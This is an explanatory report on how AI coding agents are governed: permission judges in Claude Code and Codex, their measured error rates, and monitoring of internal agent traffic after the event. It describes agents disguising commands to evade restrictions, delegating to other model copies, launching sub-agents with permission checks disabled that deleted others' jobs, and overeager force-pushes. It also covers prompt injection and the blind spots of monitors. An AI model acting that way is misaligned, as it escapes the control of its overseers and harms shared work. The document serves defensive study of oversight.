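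Lotfi and colleagues note that a sequence of actions can break a rule even when there is no attacker and no single decision is bad. A hospital agent might move several discharges earlier, each for a good medical reason, until together they violate a rule on how long patients must stay under observation. A violation can also involve several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a deal and then gives a task to a trading agent, neither agent's path alone reveals the problem. The definition includes the shared information, `Σ`, to cover such cases.

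An organisation with many policies has to combine their results. Kaptein and colleagues use the formula

`v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)`

where *v* is meant to be the probability that the step breaks at least one policy. Three policies that each return 0.2 give 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. The formula is correct only if the policies' risks are independent. If all three react to the same sensitive file, it counts one concern three times, and the system may block a step that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that policies can interact in this way and recommend running new ones in a log-only mode before enforcing them.

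The probabilities are also hard to estimate, because that would take many trajectories in which people had marked the real violations. The software from Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, currently treats the numbers as severity ratings. The definition is useful mainly for showing what information a policy needs, and yes-or-no rules like the one for the support agent can use the definition without probabilities.

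### Choosing a response and recording it

Once the system judges the support agent's email risky, it can do more than block it. It could send the email and warn a supervisor, which makes sense if the likely harm is small. It could hold the email until another check finishes, or pass the decision to a person. It could also replace the customer's account number with a placeholder and send the rest. Tallam lists six responses besides allowing and refusing: pausing, escalating, reducing permissions, changing the action, deferring it until some condition holds, and undoing it.

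Reducing permissions can prevent the problem. Once the agent opens a customer record, the system could withdraw the agent's access to outside email for the rest of the session. The system wouldn't have to judge each email, but it would also block legitimate ones.

Undoing an action is the least dependable response, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. Tallam proposes that organisations work out in advance which actions they can reverse, prepare a reversing step for each, and require explicit authorisation for the rest. Whether an action needs approval should also depend on its effect rather than its name. If a support agent needs approval for a large refund, it should also need approval for several small account credits that add up to the same amount.

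A refusal should give the governed agent a way to proceed. In *Think Before You Act*, the agent receives a list of the checks that failed and can correct the action, ask the user for missing information or explain why it cannot meet the request. If the checks flag the action again, the agent has to go back to the user. A fixed table can match each level of risk to a response, but a model is better at rewriting an email or explaining what was wrong with it.

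The organisation also needs a way to stop an agent altogether. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch before every action, so a stop order takes effect at the agent's next request. An action already under way may still finish.

The record of each decision should include the proposed action, the chain of authority, the relevant history, the policy version, the verdict and the reason. An auditor can rerun a fixed rule on the same information and get the same verdict, but a model may answer differently the second time, so the record has to preserve the model's exact input and output. This makes the record sensitive, since it can contain the customer data that the policy protects.

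Records also need protection against tampering. A common method links each entry to the one before it, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. In 2,000 trials by Tallam, this method detected 88.2% of deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the chain, where there was no later entry to expose the gap. Regularly certifying the latest entry caught these as well. The checking software can also fail. Oswal and Cadeddu say one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

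### How the proposed designs compare

Oswal and Cadeddu's design covers the widest range of functions. Its five "primitives" are discovery, identity, governance (the decision before an action), attestation (a record that outsiders can verify) and supply chain (what the agent is made of). They include supply chain because an agent with a compromised software component can still hold a valid credential and request only permitted actions. Joshi and colleagues focus on what a policy can express. Tallam focuses on delegated authority and on where decisions take effect. In Tallam's design, one "reasoning plane" decides with the full context, and four others (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision. This is meant to prevent separate systems, such as a firewall and a login system, from each approving part of an action without evaluating the whole action.

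The three designs could work together, since they mostly solve different problems. Surprisingly for proposals about governing AI agents, none relies on a language model for its normal verdicts. They provide the rules and records around a governing agent, but a model would still have to judge the cases that rules cannot settle. Tallam allows for this by letting the system escalate to another agent as well as to a person.

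| Proposal | Main contribution | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues, March 2026 | Policies that depend on the path | No experiments |
| Joshi and colleagues, June 2026 | Obligations, waivers and priorities between rules | A prototype that decided in under 10 milliseconds, with simulated credential checks |
| Oswal and Cadeddu, August 2026 | Five functions from discovery to supply chain | A few private pilots, with no measured outcomes; supply chain checks not yet connected |
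| Tallam, 2026 | Delegation chains and a wider range of responses | Simulated chains and workflows, with no live agents |

Tallam's software calculated the correct authority for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains and averaged about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision. These results show that the code applies its own definitions correctly and quickly, but they do not show how many harmful actions such a system would stop in a real company or how much useful work it would block.

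*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a complete system, although its agents control simulated robots. Over 1,000 trials, the governance layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced how often the robot carried on unsafely, from 100% of cases to 22.2%. Methods that only checked actions beforehand detected none of these changes, which is a good reason to keep monitoring actions after approving them.

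### The order of checks

Running a model on every action would be slow and expensive, so most designs start with simpler checks and use a model only for the actions those checks can't settle. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether the agent has permission to use the tool. Fixed rules then give the action a risk score between 0 and 1. Deleting a database, for example, scores 0.95. The system allows low-scoring actions, blocks high-scoring ones, and has a model judge the rest. If the model is uncertain, a further analysis considers whether the action came from the user's wishes or from planted instructions. In benchmark tests, the full system, which also filters what the agent reads, reduced successful attacks by about 42% on average compared with no protection.

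Statistical signals can sit between the rules and the model. They show whether an action resembles the agent's normal behaviour, without anyone having to define that behaviour in advance. Sequeira and colleagues instead start with a statistical classifier, which learns from earlier runs and uses the order of the agent's actions and the source of each value. The classifier settled 96.1% of decisions, a list of known values settled another 0.8%, and the remaining 3.1% went to the model. On 5,380 recorded runs, the full system blocked 96.8% of attacks and let 96.4% of harmless runs through.

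When Sequeira and colleagues replaced the classifier with handwritten patterns, the model had to decide 31% of cases, and the share of harmless runs that got through fell to 89.3%. The classifier's advantage depends on having many past runs to learn from, so a company with a newly built agent should expect to send far more cases to the model at first.

A weakness of this order is that the model never reviews an action once a low-compute check allows it. Low-compute checks should therefore decide alone mainly on actions that can do little harm or that the company can easily reverse.

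Sometimes the system should skip some checks. If the agent lacks permission or someone has activated the kill switch, the system can refuse the action at once without consulting a model. If the risk lies in free text, such as the body of an email, a list of known values won't help, so the case can go straight to the model. Warning signs should also change how the system checks later actions. After repeated violations, for example, Lin and colleagues' system applies stricter checks and takes away some of the agent's tools. If the policy requires a person to approve an irreversible action, such as a large payment, a model can prepare the case, but its approval should not replace the person's.

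## How does a governing agent approve or block an action, and how well?

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use a second model, the judge, to answer permission requests that a person used to answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise. The two systems differ in which actions they send to the judge and what evidence they give it, and many of their errors come from those choices.

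### Which actions reach the judge

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers, and only the third goes to the judge. The first contains actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, along with anything the user's own rules allow. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which skip the judge because the user can reverse them through version control. The third contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the launch of other agents.

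Users' own allow rules could let the most dangerous commands run without reaching the judge. Many people had allowed every command that starts with "python", for instance, which lets an agent run almost anything. Auto mode therefore suspends the broad rules it recognises and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic has since added exceptions to the tiers, so that edits to certain protected files go to the judge even when an allow rule covers them, and the user gets a prompt the first time the agent tries to read something outside the project.

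Codex sends the judge only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, such as a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network connection, an edit outside the permitted folders or a visit to a new website. OpenAI says Auto-review changes who reviews these requests but gives the agent no new permissions. It advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before configuring the judge to approve them.

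The difference matters for damage inside the project. A shell command that deletes the project's own source files would normally go to the judge in auto mode, but Codex could run it in the sandbox without review.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

In auto mode, the judge first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same material, reasons in writing and then decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

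The judge's instructions require it to assess what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge must assess the script, and it must treat a chain of commands as one action. The judge then compares the action with a list of block rules, looks for an exception, and considers whether the user authorised it.

At launch, more than twenty block rules covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The list is now much longer and includes disabling a test that guards security and merging a code change that no person has approved. One exception lets the agent install software packages that the project already lists. Companies can edit the rules and name the outside services they trust.

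Anthropic wants the judge to read authorisation strictly. Anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and asking "can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix. Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the judge should block every attempt to upload code until the user lifts the ban. But the ban exists only as a message in the transcript, so it disappears if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that has to hold.

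Codex's judge considers the user's intent, the agent's environment, the security rules and the probable consequences. OpenAI designed it to stop leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions that may be irreversible. It can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. When Auto-review launched, the judge was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and intent. Claude Code's auto mode launched on March 24, 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

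### What each judge sees

| Evidence | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | The relevant ones |
| The agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Results of tool calls | No | The relevant ones, shortened |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Other evidence | The project's standing instructions; whether a command would discard unsaved work | Its own read-only checks, which it rarely makes |

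Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the judge so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. An agent trying to finish a task might write, for example, that a deletion is safe because the user "implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic also hides the results of tool calls, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them, through a web page or a file, and the judge cannot obey instructions it never reads. The judge can often decide without these results. For example, sending secret settings to an unknown address goes beyond the user's request regardless of what prompted it.

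The production agent still has to read the page, so a separate scanner checks incoming material first and adds a warning if it looks like an attack. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the scanner, redirect the agent, and make it propose an action that looks acceptable to a judge that never receives the attacker's text.

Anthropic also tried giving the judge other combinations of evidence. When the judge also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped, possibly because a short transcript is easier to read. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

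Hiding the tool results can leave the judge without the information it needs to assess an action. Suppose the agent looks up the running jobs on a shared computer and then cancels "job abc123". The judge sees the cancellation but not the lookup, so it cannot tell whose job it is or whether the agent invented the ID. Codex's judge can usually see the lookup, but it also reads the agent's own account of its work and text that an attacker may have written.

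Neither judge reads the agent's hidden reasoning. If an agent plans something harmful in its reasoning but proposes a harmless-looking action, the judge has little evidence of the plan. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review should not count as protection against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

### When one agent gives work to another

A coding agent often passes parts of a job to other agents, known as subagents. A subagent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so a judge that watched only the subagent would treat the whole task as authorised, even if the first agent had made it up.

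In auto mode, the judge checks the task before the subagent starts, while the real user's messages are still available for comparison, and can refuse the handover. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the same tiers as the first agent's. When the subagent finishes, the judge reviews its actions and final report, because something it read while running may have compromised it.

This last check cannot block anything. If the judge finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report to the first agent, with a security warning at the top. By then the subagent has already acted, so the check depends on the first agent taking the warning seriously. In later versions, the judge also reviews messages that agents send one another while they work.

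### What happens after a refusal

Codex gives the agent the judge's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only by a substantially safer route and must otherwise stop and ask the user. Inside OpenAI, agents found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. Auto mode works similarly, but in most sessions the reason is now just the name of the rule the action broke. Returning a reason also makes false alarms less disruptive, because the agent can usually continue by trying something else.

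Both systems limit repeated refusals. Auto mode pauses after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users cannot change these limits. Codex ends the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. The limits keep an agent from proposing one variation after another until the judge wrongly approves one.

An agent running unattended has no one to ask for approval. Anthropic's original design ended the process when such an agent reached the limit on refusals. According to the current documentation, the refused action does not run, but the agent keeps working. A company that leaves agents running overnight may therefore want its own rule for stopping one that keeps getting refused.

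The judge can also fail to give a usable answer, for example because its reply is unreadable. Auto mode then blocks the action. Codex keeps timeouts separate from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action is unsafe.

A Codex user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The judge receives the approval but reviews the action again, and it can refuse a second time if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

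### The developers' own error rates

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it tested the feature on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | Real actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
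|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through many more of the overeager actions and leaks. That tradeoff is sensible for a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of harmless commands a day. A company whose agents take only a few actions, each with serious consequences, might prefer the stricter first stage.

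Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 tool calls included actions that skip the judge. If they did, the judge's own false-positive rate would be higher than 0.4%.

The 17% miss rate is 9 of 52 cases, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a model to notice, the true miss rate is higher.

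Retries could raise the risk further. The pause takes effect only after three refusals in a row, so an agent gets at least three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passed would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that has refused one action tends to refuse similar ones.

OpenAI's judge approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that employees had approved. It refused the other 0.9%, which would be its false-positive rate if the employees had always been right. Some employees probably approved requests without reading them, so a few of the judge's refusals may have been correct.

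Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure how often Auto-review misses dangerous actions, because real traffic contains too few of them. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The catch rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of those misses too minor to matter.

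OpenAI invented its overeager cases, while Anthropic took its cases from real work, so the 9.7% and 17% figures don't show that Codex has the better judge. Invented cases may be easier to judge, since auto mode did much better on invented leaks than on real overeager actions.

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, run ten times each against several models. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against its three models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models even without a judge, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was about two thirds lower with Auto-review, but Auto-review also restores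 the sandbox, which may account for part of the drop. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

Adversarial testers have misled both systems into approving actions they should have blocked. When the safety company Apollo Research retested a strengthened version of auto mode, it still missed some attacks.

The closest thing to evidence from everyday use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. The rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode did better at every level of severity.

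These are percentages of flagged sessions only. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than under manual approval, auto mode's percentage would fall even if it prevented no harm. Anthropic did not report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

### Misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The judge detected the force-push but accepted the clean-up request as permission for it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated that approval as permanent.

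Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People usually give loose instructions and expect the agent to fill in the details, so a judge that demands explicit permission for each detail will block a lot of work that the user wanted.

Anthropic now requires users to be more specific when they lift a block, naming both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, but naming the branch as well can clear the block. The approval covers one action unless the user says it should last. The judge should block leaks of code or secrets even if the user consents, so a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

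Codex's judge may make the same mistake, since it too can approve a risky action because the user requested it. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the judge's misses by cause.

### The test with 128 ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested how Claude Code's auto mode handles unclear permission. It used 128 routine requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored build files. The user's aim was always clear, but the request could leave open which items the user meant, how far the action should reach or how much risk was acceptable. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had permitted (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

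Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the raw counts. Together with the percentages in the paper, they yield this breakdown:

| What happened | Out of scope | Authorised | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The judge blocked it | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| The judge allowed it | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| It skipped the judge as a file edit | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| All actions | 142 | 111 | 253 |

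Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the judge. When an agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited the project's files directly to get the same result, and auto mode allows such edits without review. This happened most in the task of clearing out build files, where the miss rate was 92.9%.

The judge also did badly on the actions it reviewed, blocking 27 of 91 out-of-scope actions (30%) and 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%). On these tasks, its verdicts were no help in telling whether the user had authorised an action.

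The judge seems to have reacted to how dangerous an action looked. It missed 94.4% of out-of-scope actions when the request concerned a single item and 77.6% when the request covered the widest range of items. Deleting one of a colleague's files, for example, looks much like deleting the right file. Wrongful blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the work moved from a low-risk setting to a high-risk one.

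Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads. Anthropic's 52 cases had already struck a person as wrong, so many of them probably looked alarming. The commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, of which auto mode blocked 89%, were also clearly dangerous. Ji and colleagues instead placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so a command looked equally ordinary whichever it targeted. They also counted file edits that skip the judge, but these explain only a small part of the gap, since the miss rate without them is still 70.3%.

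### What the judge had no way of knowing

A later paper by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, offers a better explanation. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third coding agent, Qwen Code. They counted only the actions that reached a judge, and they set Codex to request approval for commands that changed anything, even inside the sandbox.

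| | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked | Tasks that ended with out-of-scope changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 13 of 128 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 54 of 128 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 24 of 128 |

Each judge reviewed its own agent's actions, so the miss rates cannot be used to rank the judges. The last column is more useful to someone choosing a product. Claude Code left the fewest unwanted changes, partly because its agent proposed far fewer out-of-scope actions.

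The three agents together proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of them broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old build files linked to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only files that belonged to that user, but the request did not say so, and a careful person with the same information could not have known the rule either.

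The high miss rates are therefore partly a product of the test. But real users also leave out rules that seem obvious to them, and a good assistant would ask before deleting a colleague's files. Anthropic's auto mode instead encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request that gave its scope, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the judges review the same actions again.

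| | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Blocked wrongly, original request | Blocked wrongly, scope stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when a developer only makes a judge stricter or more lenient. The first column differs from the earlier results because Yang and colleagues repeated the reviews. Claude Code's judge missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds, so a single verdict on an unclear case depends partly on chance.

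Using a stronger model as the judge did not solve the problem. A more powerful OpenAI model missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the standard one missed 77. A stronger Anthropic model missed only 1 of 24, but it refused to answer at the second stage every time, and auto mode treats a missing answer as a block.

Showing the judge the results of earlier tool calls did not help either when the request left out the scope. In a test shared by nine models, the miss rate was 58% without the results and 62% with them. When the request stated the scope, the results reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%. They helped most with job cancellations, where the command contains only a number. Judges that knew the rule missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they could not see who owned the job, and 4% when they had the tool results. This difference measures how much detection auto mode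 loses by hiding those results, at least for commands of this kind.

Codex's remaining errors had another cause. Its judge rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, and it can approve a poorly authorised action if it doesn't rate the risk as high. In one round with the scope stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. OpenAI could address this with a fixed rule that blocks any action with a low authorisation rating.

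Stating the scope helped the production agents more than it helped the judges. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope statements added, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. But the scope statements came from the test's answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Yang and colleagues did not test how well the judges perform with the partial instructions a busy user would write.

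### Harm hidden inside a command

Clear permission does not help if the judge cannot tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its history, so a judge that reads only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

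Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also destroyed a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Under Anthropic's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The test used another company's model as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships.

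Their own system, Caper, runs each command before the judge decides. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, a sealed environment with no network access, and runs the command there. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and gives the judge a short report. If the judge approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

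When this procedure replaced auto mode's judging process, with the same agent and judge models, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins. The improvement was smaller on SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks with a wider range of harms, where the harm rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

The report of observed effects made the biggest difference to false alarms. In the researchers' own setup, a judge that read the whole conversation without the report reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them and harm fell to 7.8%.

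Caper can only undo what happens inside the container, not an email or a bank transfer, so it has to run commands without a network connection first. It suits coding agents much better than agents that deal with customers or move money. Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test Codex, because in Codex's default setting most of the harms in their tasks would happen inside the workspace and never reach Codex's judge.

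## What does review after the event find, and which agents does it miss?

Review after the event can cover the many actions that never reach a judge, such as most of what Codex does inside its sandbox.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it reviews the coding agents its staff use. A monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything the agent read and did, including the hidden reasoning that the judges in Codex and Claude Code do not see. It gives suspicious conversations a severity level, and the more serious cases go to people for review within 30 minutes.

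SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that by then the monitor had been running for five months and had processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, or at most one for every ten thousand trajectories. OpenAI's own staff triggered many of them by provoking bad behaviour as a test, so there were fewer genuine cases than alerts.

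In most of the genuine cases, the agent was trying too hard to finish a task. Some agents disguised commands to get past a restriction, some called another copy of the model to do what they could not, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sabotage and no evidence of aims beyond the task. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) likewise reports that most of the events Google DeepMind's monitor flagged in a million coding tasks came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, not hostile intent.

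In a much stranger case from OpenAI, an automated program kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of requests, the agent began replying with instructions of its own, including one to delete the folder that normally holds a user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. No person was taking part in the conversation, so the behavior might well have gone unnoticed without the monitor.

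### Why employees' reports do not give a miss rate

OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employees' reports. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they might have missed. This result does not establish how much the monitor misses, though failing the test would have revealed a serious weakness.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains why comparing a monitor's results with employee reports can understate its miss rate. If employees notice only the obvious cases, the comparison covers only those. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, and the damage is plain in 20 of them but buried in a long log in the other 80. Employees report 10 of the plain cases. A monitor that catches all 20 plain cases and none of the others will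 catch every case employees reported but still miss 80% of all cases.

The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported only ten cases, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. With a hundred reports, it would almost never catch them all.

The lack of any alert at the highest level is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that OpenAI's agents do not scheme, or that the monitor does not detect scheming in what it reads. The deliberate tests are more informative because the people running them know how many they ran and can count the ones the monitor missed.

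### How much Anthropic reads

OpenAI says its monitoring covers all but 0.1% of its internal coding traffic, and Anthropic samples much of its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the system in an appendix, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in detail in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Two models read internal traffic after the event. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only what the agent wrote, while Claude Opus 4.8 also reads what the agent received, such as instructions and tool results.

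The share they read depends on the type of traffic. A *scaffold* here is the software around a model that turns it into an agent.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---:|
| Output with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | The agent's output | 100% |
| Output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | The agent's output | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a real impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Input and output | 25% |
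| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| An extra sample of all traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. A filter then removes common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying actions. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week by hand. OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, so the two companies asked people to review similar numbers of cases.

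Sampling is much better at finding repeated behavior than single events. If agents do something worrying 1,000 times in traffic sampled at 0.2%, the sample has a 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, chance of including at least one instance. If they do it once, the chance is 0.2%, unless the other monitor flags it. A low sampling rate is therefore reasonable for learning how agents usually go wrong, but it is very unlikely to catch a single disastrous command.

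*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), another commentary, written from a security specialist's point of view, notes that about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach the second monitor at some point. But the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

The list of behaviours that monitors look for also limits what they find. Anthropic's list includes severe violations of the user's intent, deception of the user, sabotage of the task, weakened security and attempts to make an agent harder to observe. Mowshowitz would add a category for anything the monitor cannot explain, since odd behaviour is often the first sign of a problem nobody has listed. This would produce more false alarms, but the case of the agent that started giving orders to a clock program supports adding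 it.

### The sub-agents that deleted the jobs

Anthropic discovered the worst gap in its monitoring through the damage it allowed. An employee had given an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored this employee's use of AI. The main agent followed old instructions that nobody had revisited and started its sub-agents with permission checks turned off. The sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

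Staff found the agents because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but according to the security commentary, nobody can confirm this without a monitoring record. The missing record also meant that nobody received a warning or could later establish what had gone wrong. Clearer job names might help if the agent confused two names, but not if it decided that other people's jobs were in its way.

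Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from turning off the permission checks. When the report came out, the monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters. On August 31, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

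### How agents end up outside the monitoring

Monitoring usually covers a particular employee account, coding tool or service that passes requests to the model, so it misses any agent that runs outside what it covers. In the case of the deleted jobs, neither the employee's account nor the sub-agents' sessions fed the monitor. A company can close this kind of gap by making each new agent inherit the monitoring of the agent that started it, or by checking the task when one agent hands it to another, as auto mode does.

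Review can also miss agents in unusual set-ups. OpenAI says the traffic it cannot see comes mainly from custom-built or local ones. Monitoring teams connect the most popular tools first because each connection covers thousands of sessions. An engineer's home-made agent takes nearly as much work to connect and adds only a few sessions, so teams tend to leave it until later. The engineer may also have built it because the standard tool could not do the job, for instance because it lacked access to some system.

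Review can also miss the work of agents that use unregistered tools. Anthropic's sampling rates depend on recognising common scaffolds and signs of tool use. If an engineer connects an agent to a new deployment tool whose calls lack the usual signs, the agent's traffic could be sampled at 0.02% instead of 5% or 25%. The agent would still appear in the logs, but a monitor would hardly ever read its work.

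Anthropic deliberately leaves certain non-coding uses out of review, though it logs most of them. According to Mowshowitz, it also skips steps in which the agent calls no tool, on the assumption that such steps cannot do damage. Mowshowitz objects that an agent might use those steps to plan something or to talk a user into something. A small random sample of every kind of activity would show whether the assumption is right. Anthropic's 0.02% sample partly does this, but it is too small and irregular to reveal much.

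Review can also miss a gap in the safeguards when the mistake that causes it also turns off the log. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting on the accounts of outside contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models turned off the filters for dangerous biology. The security commentary reports that it also turned off the log of what those filters would have flagged, so no sign of the problem appeared for eleven months. The problem affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The exchanges were between people and models and didn't involve agents at work, but a company could easily make the same mistake with its agents.

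In that case Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could run a new check on them. The check flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of authorised testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. A company that stores its agents' trajectories can likewise check them after a gap in monitoring, unless the gap also stopped the storage.

### Why an average hides the problem

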